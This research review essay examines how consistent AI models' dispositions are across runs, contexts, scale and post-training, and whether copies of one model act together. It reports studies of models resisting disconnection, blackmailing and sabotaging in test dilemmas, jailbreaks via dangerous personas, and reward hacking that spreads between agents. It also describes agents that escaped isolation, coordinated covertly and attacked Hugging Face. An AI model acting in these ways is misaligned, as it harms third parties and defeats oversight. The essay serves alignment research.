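A model's inconsistent mistakes on exam questions are weak evidence about its values. A doctor who guesses differently each time about a rare disease may still be honest with every patient. GPQA errors mostly reflect gaps in a model's knowledge, and a model can answer these questions inconsistently while its refusals and preferences stay the same.

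The safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected or having its training goals changed, are more relevant. The researchers counted answers that differed from the one labelled as safe. Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every run of one question about disconnection. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it shows that such instability exists but not how common it is.

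Error-incoherence generally rose with reasoning length on these questions too, but the results were noisier. The researchers left out question sets without a noticeable trend, which makes the pattern look more regular than it was. They also had models answer in their own words and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. These lists varied more after longer reasoning, with a few exceptions, though some of this variation may only be in wording.

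A high error-incoherence score on a safety question can also mean that the model usually answers safely. With two options and squared error, the score equals the share of safe answers, just as it equals the pass rate on a test. A model that resists disconnection in every run scores 0%, and one that resists in one run out of ten scores 90%.

The safety questions provide little evidence about the effect of size because they don't compare models that differ only in parameter count. They are also questionnaire items, and conduct on a long task can be far more uniform. In Järviniemi and colleagues' replays, Claude Mythos 5 attacked every time, even when told that its target was real, which would be an error-incoherence of 0%. However, the replays started just before the attack, so they all shared the same earlier steps, where separate runs might have diverged.

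### Opposite effects of reasoning

When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget on GPQA, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This is compatible with the finding that longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors. Models may reason longest on the questions they are least sure about, and a larger budget may still improve their answers overall.

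Light reasoning changed models' moral judgments little. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 scenarios, both with reasoning off (or at its minimum, for Gemini 3 Flash) and with light reasoning. The usual verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash and in 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes are probably noise, since verdicts differed between repeated runs of the same setting in up to 7 scenarios.

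Madur also varied details such as a person's race, age or job in ten dilemmas. Reasoning reduced the number of dilemmas with inconsistent verdicts from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from two to one for GPT-5.5. These counts are tiny, and the amount of reasoning varied widely between models, from an average of 33 tokens for Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

The table sets these results beside the ladder and personality tests described earlier.

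| Study | Task | Sampling | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajayi and colleagues | Choices between outcomes | Temperature 0 | More curves without a dip in five of six models |
| Tosato and colleagues | Personality ratings | Temperature 0.6 | More varied ratings |
| Hägele and colleagues | Science questions | Random sampling | Slightly lower error-incoherence, except in Sonnet 4 |
| Madur | Moral scenarios | Temperature 0 for three models, provider's default for two | Few changed verdicts |

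The first two results needn't conflict, because reasoning could make a model's usual choices more orderly while making individual runs more varied. Ajayi and colleagues tested at temperature 0, so they could measure whether the usual choices followed the order of the outcomes, but learned little about how much those choices vary between runs. Part of the gain in the GPT-5.4 family also came with flatter curves, which pass the ladder test more easily.

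Temperature may explain part of the increase in the spread of Tosato and colleagues' personality ratings when models reason before answering. Models ran at a temperature of 0.6 both with and without reasoning, which favours the most likely option at each step. If a model that answers directly gives a rating of 4 an 80% probability and 5 a 20% probability, it will pick 4 in about 91% of runs, with a standard deviation of 0.29. A model that reasons first makes hundreds of random choices before giving a rating. If 80% of its arguments lead to 4 and 20% to 5, the standard deviation is 0.40, although its overall inclination is the same.

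Tosato and colleagues found that with reasoning, the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models mostly became more certain of the digit they wrote, while their ratings varied more. They attribute this to models producing different justifications in different runs, each leading to its own rating. Their DeepSeek comparison is less informative because it sets V3 against R1, two separately trained models.

Reasoning plausibly makes answers more consistent when there is something to work out. A model can work out the answer to a science question or notice that one outcome is a better version of another, so it tends to reach the same answer across different runs and wordings. It can't work out in the same way whether to rate itself 2 or 3 on "is sometimes shy", and more reasoning mainly gives it more ways to justify either rating. GPT-5.4's pass rate on the ladders rose from 56% to 90% for the category that includes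 saving lives, but only from 7% to 10% for religion. However, the religion figure comes from a single ladder, and this explanation doesn't account for why reasoning made GLM-4.5 Hybrid less consistent.

A proper test would run one model at one temperature, with and without reasoning, on both kinds of question. It would also have to separate variation between runs from shifts between contexts, because improving one kind of stability may not improve another. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model practised moral argument and scored its own attempts. Afterwards, swapping the order of the options reversed 6.6% of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But it accepted the user's framing slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%), and in 44% of conflicts it still sided with whichever party was telling the story.

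## How training and size could make dispositions more or less dependent on context

Greater size could make a model's dispositions either more or less dependent on context. A larger model may be better at recognising two wordings as the same question, which would make its answers more consistent. It may also be better at identifying who is asking and what kind of text it is writing, which could make its answers depend more on context. Post-training can also have either effect, and so far researchers have clearer evidence about the effects of post-training than about those of size.

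### Recognising a question and noticing its setting

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examined how models represent prompts that mean the same thing. They put 500 questions from each of several datasets into 12 equivalent templates and compared the resulting activations. Their analysis relies on an approximate upper limit:

$$|\Delta \log p| \le \|g\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|$$

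Here Δ log p is the difference in the correct answer's log probability between two prompts, Δh is the difference between their activations, and g measures how strongly the log probability responds to small changes in the activations. If a model represented both prompts almost identically, Δh would be close to zero, and so would Δ log p.

An image classifier's representations of pictures of the same kind of object move closer together as it processes them, but the language models' representations of equivalent prompts moved further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Forcing this distance to zero at one layer made the outputs less sensitive to wording.

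That intervention is better evidence than the growing distance. A high upper limit allows large differences between answers but doesn't cause them. The distance may also grow only because all of a model's activations get larger from layer to layer. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu first scaled the activations to length 1, which limits any distance to 2, so a distance of 70 must have been measured on activations that weren't scaled this way. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters, so we don't know whether much larger models bring equivalent prompts closer together.

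Sycophancy may be an example of the opposite effect, in which a model responds too readily to its context. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which sycophancy increased with both model size and training to follow instructions. A model has to work out a user's opinion before it can adopt it, and larger models are probably better at this.

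### False claims and stray words

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that size can have opposite effects. It examines contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour a word because it appeared earlier in the text. The models completed factual statements such as "The capital of Germany is", preceded by another sentence or word.

The researchers measured how much this addition raised the logit of the distracting word. A logit is the raw score a model gives a word before it converts all the scores into probabilities. Raising a word's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any unaffected word by about 2.7. Across seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, the increase E followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

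$$E(N) = a \cdot N^b$$

A negative exponent b means that larger models are less affected. The last column below converts each exponent into the effect of making a model ten times larger.

| Added text | Distracting word | Exponent *b* | Pull on a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Munich | −0.33 | 0.47× |
| Related fact: "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | Paris | −0.14 | 0.73× |
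| Irrelevant fact: "The water is warm." | warm | +0.09 | 1.23× |
| Random word: "Calculator." | Calculator | +0.22 | 1.65× |

The pull of false claims fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest, while the pull of random words rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns from the context and at rejecting claims that conflict with what they learned in training. Random words contain no claim to reject, so better copying would increase their pull.

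The increase in copying is probably less harmful than it sounds. In the largest model, the random word's odds rise about sevenfold, but "Calculator" is so improbable as an answer to the question of Germany's capital that the model's answer will hardly ever change. Some copying also improves these models' predictions, because they are base models and words that have appeared once in a document tend to appear again.

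The study tested only facts, so its results may not apply to preferences. A model that has learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany has knowledge that can counter a false claim about it, but it may have learned nothing comparable about whether a kayak is better than a painting. If so, greater size would do more to stabilize dispositions that training has firmly established than other dispositions, though this is speculative.

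### Value questions before and after post-training

In an early study, base models answered questions about values more consistently than their post-trained versions. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, in four languages. One measure, topic inconsistency, tracks how much a model's support for something varies across related questions, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. Completely reversing support between related questions gives a score of about 0.46.

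On controversial US topics, Llama 3 70B's average score was 0.12 as a base model and 0.19 after post-training, compared with 0.29 for 84 people. The post-trained model's score varied much more by topic, from near 0 for women's rights to about 0.4 for euthanasia, while the base model scored about 0.1 and 0.2 on those topics. Post-trained models were generally steadier on uncontroversial topics such as national parks, which fits the idea that context matters less where training has established a clear answer.

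The base models may have looked consistent because they were undecided. Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to each answer, using a variant of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The standard version runs from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1. On that scale, a model that moves from 60% support to 40% scores only 0.03, while one that moves from 90% to 10% scores 0.53, even though both have reversed their usual answer. A base model that stays near 50% on everything will therefore look consistent on every topic, which would also explain why its scores varied so little.

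Some of the variation is also reasonable, since a person can disapprove of euthanasia and still want it to be legal. Paraphrases of a single question give no such reason for answers to differ. Post-training seems to have made Llama 3 70B more consistent across them, although it made the other models less consistent. (The paper's text and a figure caption disagree about the direction of the change for Llama 3, but both describe it as the exception, which fits only this reading.) The researchers didn't test whether the results depend on model size, because small models had trouble formatting their answers.

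Several later comparisons suggest that post-training makes dispositions more stable. Han and colleagues found that assistant versions gave less varied personality ratings than base models, and Dies and colleagues found that assistant versions mostly had more stable beliefs. The GLM-4.5 base model also passed far fewer of the ladder tests than its assistant version.

Post-training can also create preferences that affect what a model writes outside its own replies. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a test in which a user offers a model two tasks and says a coin flip will decide between them. Heads means calculating a dice probability, and tails means writing a script to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result, so the model must continue the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%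 of the time. The preference held across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin. The base model behind Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side about 50%.

This influence is limited, because without the formatting that marks a conversation, post-trained models mostly continue text as base models do. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", it treated them as part of a code file and completed the file.

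### One character among many

Marks and colleagues explain such results with the persona selection model. A base model has to learn to simulate many characters to predict text by and about many kinds of people. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. For instance, training a model to write insecure code can also make it express a wish to harm people, because someone who sneaks flaws into code is more likely to be malicious. The effect disappears if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, because the Assistant is then only doing what it was asked to do.

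Taken literally, this means that the model holds probabilities over characters and updates them on evidence. A prompt is evidence too. Let A be the Assistant, V a villainous AI from fiction and x the prompt. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(V \mid x)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(V)} \times \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid V)}$$

Greater size could make a model more dependent on context, while further post-training could make it less so. Suppose post-training has made the Assistant 99 times as likely as the villain, and the prompt is so much like a thriller that it is 200 times as likely to appear in a story about the villain as in a conversation with the Assistant. The odds are then 99 to 200, which gives the villain a probability of 67%. A larger model might detect subtler hints in the prompt, so that the ratio is 2,000 instead of 200 and the villain's probability rises to 95%. But if further post-training had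 made the Assistant 9,999 times as likely as the villain and the ratio were still 200, the villain's probability would be only 2%.

The numbers are invented, and Marks and colleagues consider the literal version too strong for the evidence. They are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. They discuss the alternative that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters, for example to keep each user engaged. Such a model would behave like a coherent character within each conversation, but the character would sometimes differ between conversations.

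They expect that much more post-training could give models goals that don't belong to any character. They didn't notice their account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers substantially increased post-training, but they didn't measure this.

### How far conversations pull a model from the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of the Assistant persona in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, while answering 240 questions about its views and conduct. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers in which the model had taken on the role.

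They then found the direction in which these averages differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters to professional ones such as reviewers and consultants, with the default Assistant near the professional end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default Assistant's average activations and the average across all the roles.

When the researchers pushed the models along this axis, away from the Assistant, the models more often claimed to be people with names and birthplaces. A similar push towards the Assistant made two base models write more in the voice of helpful professionals, such as therapists, and less about religious purposes. Post-training therefore seems to build the Assistant partly from characters that the base model already represents.

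The researchers measured how far conversations move a model along the axis by having other models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed near the Assistant end when discussing coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though nobody was trying to manipulate them.

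Lu and colleagues call this persona drift, but the model's position on the axis seems to depend mainly on the user's latest message, not on the gradual buildup that the name suggests. The content of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. A return to ordinary questions might therefore bring the model back, though in real conversations each message also depends on the earlier ones.

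A model's distance from the Assistant is only a rough predictor of whether it will comply with harmful requests. In another experiment, a model first answered a question in some role and then received a harmful request. Its position on the axis during the first answer correlated moderately (0.39–0.52) with how often it complied. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but those playing the demon complied more often.

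The researchers also tried to hold two of the models, Qwen and Llama, in place. At each of several layers, they adjusted the activations h whenever their position along the axis v fell below a threshold τ:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If v has length 1, the threshold is 5 and the current position is 3, the method moves the activations 2 units towards the Assistant. If the position is already 5 or above, it changes nothing. The method reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a dangerous persona by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. Such prompts had worked 65–89% of the time without it, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed. None of the four tests measured fiction or role-play, where users have a good reason to want a different character.

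Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant persona. The study can't show whether larger models are tethered more tightly, because it used only one size from each model family.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Developers can directly train a model to respond the same way when irrelevant context changes. In Irpan and colleagues' main method, the researchers record a model's answer to a plain prompt. They then add something that shouldn't matter, such as the user's preferred answer or a story that disguises a harmful request, and train the model to give the recorded answer to the altered prompt. A second method trains the model's activations on the altered prompt to match those on the plain one.

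With reasoning off, the first method cut the success rate of disguised requests against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test set. The table gives averages over two sets of disguised requests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Trained to match | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
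| Activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |

Training on recorded answers was far more effective against disguised requests, but the model also refused more harmless ones, so some of its extra consistency came from refusing more often in general. The size of the increase in harmless requests refused is uncertain because there were only 191 of them. The researchers note that milder settings made this increase smaller but lost some of the safety gain. Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally.

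The experiments also cast doubt on Liu and Chu's explanation of prompt sensitivity. In Gemma 3 4B, training on recorded answers reduced sycophancy even though the activations for the plain and altered prompts moved further apart. Models can evidently answer two prompts the same way without representing them similarly.

Developers who use consistency training still have to choose which changes to a prompt the model should learn to ignore. A model that learns to ignore all fictional framing, for example, might refuse reasonable requests for crime novels. The method also preserves whatever the model already does, so Irpan and colleagues used only disguised requests whose plain versions the model had refused. Otherwise, they could have trained it to be consistently unsafe.

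### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Training on good conduct in one situation doesn't always improve conduct in others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved after training on different data.

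| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about ethics (about 30 million) | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples (about 85 million) | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users (3 million) | about 1% |
| Ethical advice, without a final rewrite of the answers | 19% |

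In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only has to answer in conversation. Yet training on this data worked as well on the test as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. It also did better on a broader automated audit, while training on near-copies of the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on audit measures that differed from the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in less similar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

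The quality of the reasoning in the training data seems to have mattered more than the type of situation. The last row of the table shows that the advice data did little good unless Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The results therefore don't show that training works best when it differs from the test. A model that learns why blackmail is wrong can apply that reason in other situations, but one that only sees an AI decline to blackmail may learn only about that kind of story.

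Some of the results fit the persona selection model well. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude, so its good conduct may have been tied partly to the Claude character. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though most of the stories were unrelated to blackmail. But the models, even Opus 4.5, still gave different answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think".

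Gaps in the training data can also explain why behavior varies between situations. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models used ordinary chat, without tools. When researchers added tool descriptions to these conversations and varied the instructions more, the model's behavior in the dilemmas improved faster during training, even though it never needed the tools. A similar gap may also help explain why other models refuse less reliably when they have tools.

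Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the effects lasted through later training. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on constitutional documents, and then gave all four reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The three versions trained on the documents kept their advantage over the fourth. So later training doesn't necessarily erase what a model learned about its character, though training that rewards only completing tasks might have a different effect.

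### Whether the lessons reach new situations

Anthropic's researchers differ in how optimistic they are about this kind of training. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His reasons for his team's new priorities include AI systems attacking real people and computers and trying to cover up forbidden actions.

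The two views are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of the simpler methods generalised poorly. But later events give some reason for caution about the better methods too. By May 2026, Anthropic had applied them to every production model since Opus 4.5. Claude Mythos 5 presumably received similar training, but it still attacked a real software project in July. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, so the failure wasn't inevitable. However, models are getting better at recognising tests, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from better training.

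In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Researchers could already measure these failures, which makes them easier to correct than failures nobody has anticipated. The success on larger models shows that a method developed on a small model can still work on a bigger one, but not that the training generalizes more widely in the bigger model. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how their own methods scale.

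## What the trend predicts for copies of one model

If larger and newer models give less noisy answers, copies of one model should agree more often when they receive similar contexts. The trend doesn't show whether they will also agree when their users, tasks or roles differ, because that depends on how far context shifts their dispositions. Even copies with identical dispositions can work against each other if they serve different users.

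### Unity without negotiation

The argument that copies would act as one is older than today's language models. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulations, software that mimics a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties, and the owner could test copies exhaustively before relying on them. Shulman concluded that such copies could solve problems that people need contracts and courts to solve. For example, if making too many further copies would drive down their earnings, they could all limit their copying without a law requiring it.

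He also raised the main doubt, that copies' values could drift apart because they have different experiences, and cited a 2007 debate on this that included the economist Robin Hanson. He proposed deleting each copy after a short time and replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved state. He imagined an ideologically uniform police force staffed this way.

Language models already work somewhat like this, because each new conversation starts from the same weights. But a saved emulation includes one person's memories and character, while a model's weights can produce many characters, such as the simulated Sanders and Trump described earlier. Two copies of a language model with different instructions can therefore differ from their first word, even though short conversations prevent drift.

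In Shulman's argument, too, identical motives are not enough to unify copies. Copies of a person who cares mainly about herself would each try to avoid her own deletion. Shulman reserves "superorganism" for groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared aim, and he expects their makers to strengthen this willingness through selection and training, which would be unnecessary if copying alone produced it.

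### How often copies agree

Suppose one copy acts in a certain way with probability p and another with probability q, independently of each other. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, split the chance that two such choices differ into a shift and two noise terms:

$$P(\text{disagree}) = (p-q)^2 + p(1-p) + q(1-q)$$

The formula describes one agent's choices in successive rounds of a game, but the algebra is the same for two copies of a model. The formula resembles the earlier split of a model's answers into average, shift and noise.

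| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Disagreement from shift | Disagreement from noise | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.18 | 82% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 11% |

In the top two rows, both copies lean the same way, and less noise makes them agree more. In the bottom two rows, context makes them lean opposite ways, and less noise makes them agree less. Rewriting the formula shows why:

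$$P(\text{agree}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The product is positive if both copies favor the same option and negative if they favor different ones, and its magnitude grows as either copy chooses its favored option more consistently. Less noise therefore makes copies agree more often only if the shifts between their contexts are too small to reverse the usual choice.

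Even if any two copies of a model almost always agree, a large group of them may rarely be unanimous. If 1,000 copies each independently act a certain way with probability 0.99, all of them will do so only about 0.004% of the time (0.99^1000). On average 990 will, and it is practically certain that at least 970 will.

Ten dissenters can't prevent something that only needs a large majority, but even one could expose a secret plan. If each of the 1,000 copies had an independent 0.2% chance of reporting the plan to a human, the chance of at least one report would be about 86%.

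These figures assume that the copies choose independently, but a shared context can make their choices correlated. Suppose all 1,000 copies read the same daily notice, and it leads all of them to act on 99 days out of 100 and none of them to act on the other day. Each copy still acts with probability 0.99, but now all 1,000 act together 99% of the time. A researcher who tested copies one at a time would find the same 99% rate whether or not their choices were independent, and so couldn't tell whether all the copies would act together.

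### The same disposition, different goals

A thousand copies of a perfectly loyal lawyer would have the same disposition, but they could represent both sides of the same lawsuit. Similarly, the disposition "help my user" gives each copy of a model a different goal, depending on its user. A goal such as "prevent a nuclear war" would be the same for every copy.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested up to five frontier models in 77 scenarios involving a shared resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. It compared a team of agents running the same model, each serving its own user, with a single coordinator agent that served all the users.

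In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 coordinator. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Each comparison used the same weights, so the gap came from dividing the users' requests among separate contexts.

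Conflict explains only part of this. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. (Sonnet 5 judged whether agents had consented, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against human ones.) But Opus 5 teams still did much worse than their coordinator. In bigger teams, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. A disposition to hold back may be harmless in one agent but can keep a group from acting if every agent has it.

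Identical weights hadn't given the agents a common plan, but sharing more context often restored the teams' performance. In a related test, four users' agents competed to get software changes approved before a deadline. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value by default, but about 97% once every agent knew the release manager's order of priority. At the clinic, giving every agent three more instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

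Lorè and colleagues show that copies can also make the same choice every round and still score poorly. They had two copies of the same small model play ten rounds of several simple games. In one game, both copies earned 3 points if they both chose A, and nothing if they both chose B. In 583 of 600 games without messages, both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B switched their choice every round, and in 88% of those 583 they switched in step. In those games they averaged 1.5 points a round, half of what they would have earned by always choosing A.

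When the copies could exchange a sentence before each round, switching across all four models and all the games fell from 63.8% to 18.9%, and the copies settled on A together much more often. These models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones might not show the same pattern. But the result shows that making the same choice is different from making choices that work well together, a distinction the argument for unity overlooks.

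### What a copy counts as itself

If a model is disposed to protect itself, its copies' goals also depend on what "itself" refers to. *Persona self replication experiment*, a companion post to *The Artificial Self* (Douglas and colleagues, 2026), lists five possibilities: the instance (one running copy), the weights, the persona, the lineage, and the scaffolded system (the model and the software around it). A copy that identified with its own conversation might try to prolong it by keeping the user talking, while another copy would have no stake in that conversation. If both identified with their weights, they would want to protect the same thing.

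A persona could give copies of different models a shared goal, or divide copies of one model that play different characters, so the boundaries between groups needn't match the boundaries between models. The post's experiment transferred a persona from one model to others fairly faithfully by fine-tuning them with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Little evidence so far suggests that models prefer to see themselves as one large group. When models rated descriptions of possible identities in *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, a deliberately incoherent version of the "character" identity scored higher than the "collective" identity on several measures. However, these ratings are self-descriptions, which have been poor predictors of behaviour.

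Training could change the ratings too. *How anthropomorphic assumptions about AI identity might create confusion and suffering* argues that AI systems need not identify with a single instance, but may come to do so because people shape them to resemble humans. Training models to identify with their weights would remove one source of conflict between copies, and might make them more willing to protect one another.

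### Cheating that spreads between copies

A model that rarely breaks a rule when working alone can break it almost every time after seeing another agent do so. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code designed only to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

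OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. When the record contained a cheating submission marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

With these rates, the agreement formula predicts that two copies that have both seen an accepted cheat would make the same choice 89% of the time, and two that have both seen only honest work would do so 92% of the time. One copy from each group would agree with the other only about 10% of the time, even though all the copies have the same weights and the same instructions about cheating.

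An accepted cheat isn't a good reason to break an explicit rule, so this counts as a failure of context-invariance. Some agents treated the acceptance as permission. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But 68% is still high, and in another experiment 34% of agents cheated even though an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. The record probably also encouraged cheating by showing the agents code that passed.

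Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network and didn't label any work as accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Differences in character can't explain this gap, as they might in a human network where similar people tend to be neighbours, because every agent ran the same model. Timing could still explain some of it, since cheating rose from round to round and other experiments showed that seeing honest teammates fail was enough to make agents cheat more.

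Warnings also spread. In small teams, one unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 when an honest agent had posted one warning, and to 2 after two warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the cheat had been accepted in the record, and 82% of agents still cheated after one warning.

Most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over without the earlier conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This supports Shulman's remedy of replacing copies often, at least for values that drift because of what a copy has read. Replacement would help less if the new copies could read the old record.

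Other models responded differently to the same record. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So seeing others cheat doesn't affect every model, and developers may be able to train against it. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and only on programming problems, so it isn't clear whether this resistance extends to other Anthropic models or other tasks.

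### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The largest known case of copies acting together was an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, intending to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the messages and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

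At first sight, this looks like the unity Shulman described. About 95% of the agents were instances of one internal OpenAI model. They shared discoveries freely, and METR saw no sign that they tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

But the attack doesn't show that the model had a standing inclination to attack Hugging Face. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20% were taking part until one agent made a breakthrough, and within hours the share rose to over 90%. The weights didn't change in that time, so the rise came from what the agents read and from the new opportunity.

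The agents were also in a similar situation before they shared a message board. Many ExploitGym tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had one of these tasks. The 1,200 were therefore not a random sample of the tens of thousands. Of these 1,200, 700 joined, but that is weak evidence of what the same model would do with a solvable task, or without a message board.

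METR's analysis of the agents' motives points the same way. It covered the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
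| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents wanted to know how the test was scored, which would help each with its own task. Far fewer mentioned helping others. The attack can be explained mostly by agents having similar but separate goals that one discovery happened to help with, and partly by concern for the group. An AI model classified these motives and METR didn't check the results in detail, so small differences in the table mean little.

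The sacrifices are better evidence of a shared goal, but in many cases the agents gave up little. Those that volunteered often believed they had already ruined their own chance of passing. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run early for the team, then agreed after others urged it to. Another promised to take part in a risky experiment, tried to delay it by two hours, and seems to have gone through with it only under pressure. According to an OpenAI researcher, the company had also trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, so their helpfulness may have come from that training and not from recognising copies of themselves.

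The agents also had to negotiate. They appointed owners for shared files, announced holds and allowed vetoes. Even so, they sometimes overwrote one another's work, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to its plan. After a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. Sharing the same weights may have made this coordination easier. METR noticed that agents often understood extremely terse messages immediately, possibly because they were similar models working on similar tasks.

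Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. METR describes one that judged it malicious and did not take part. Its absence made no visible difference, because the attack needed many agents but not all of them.

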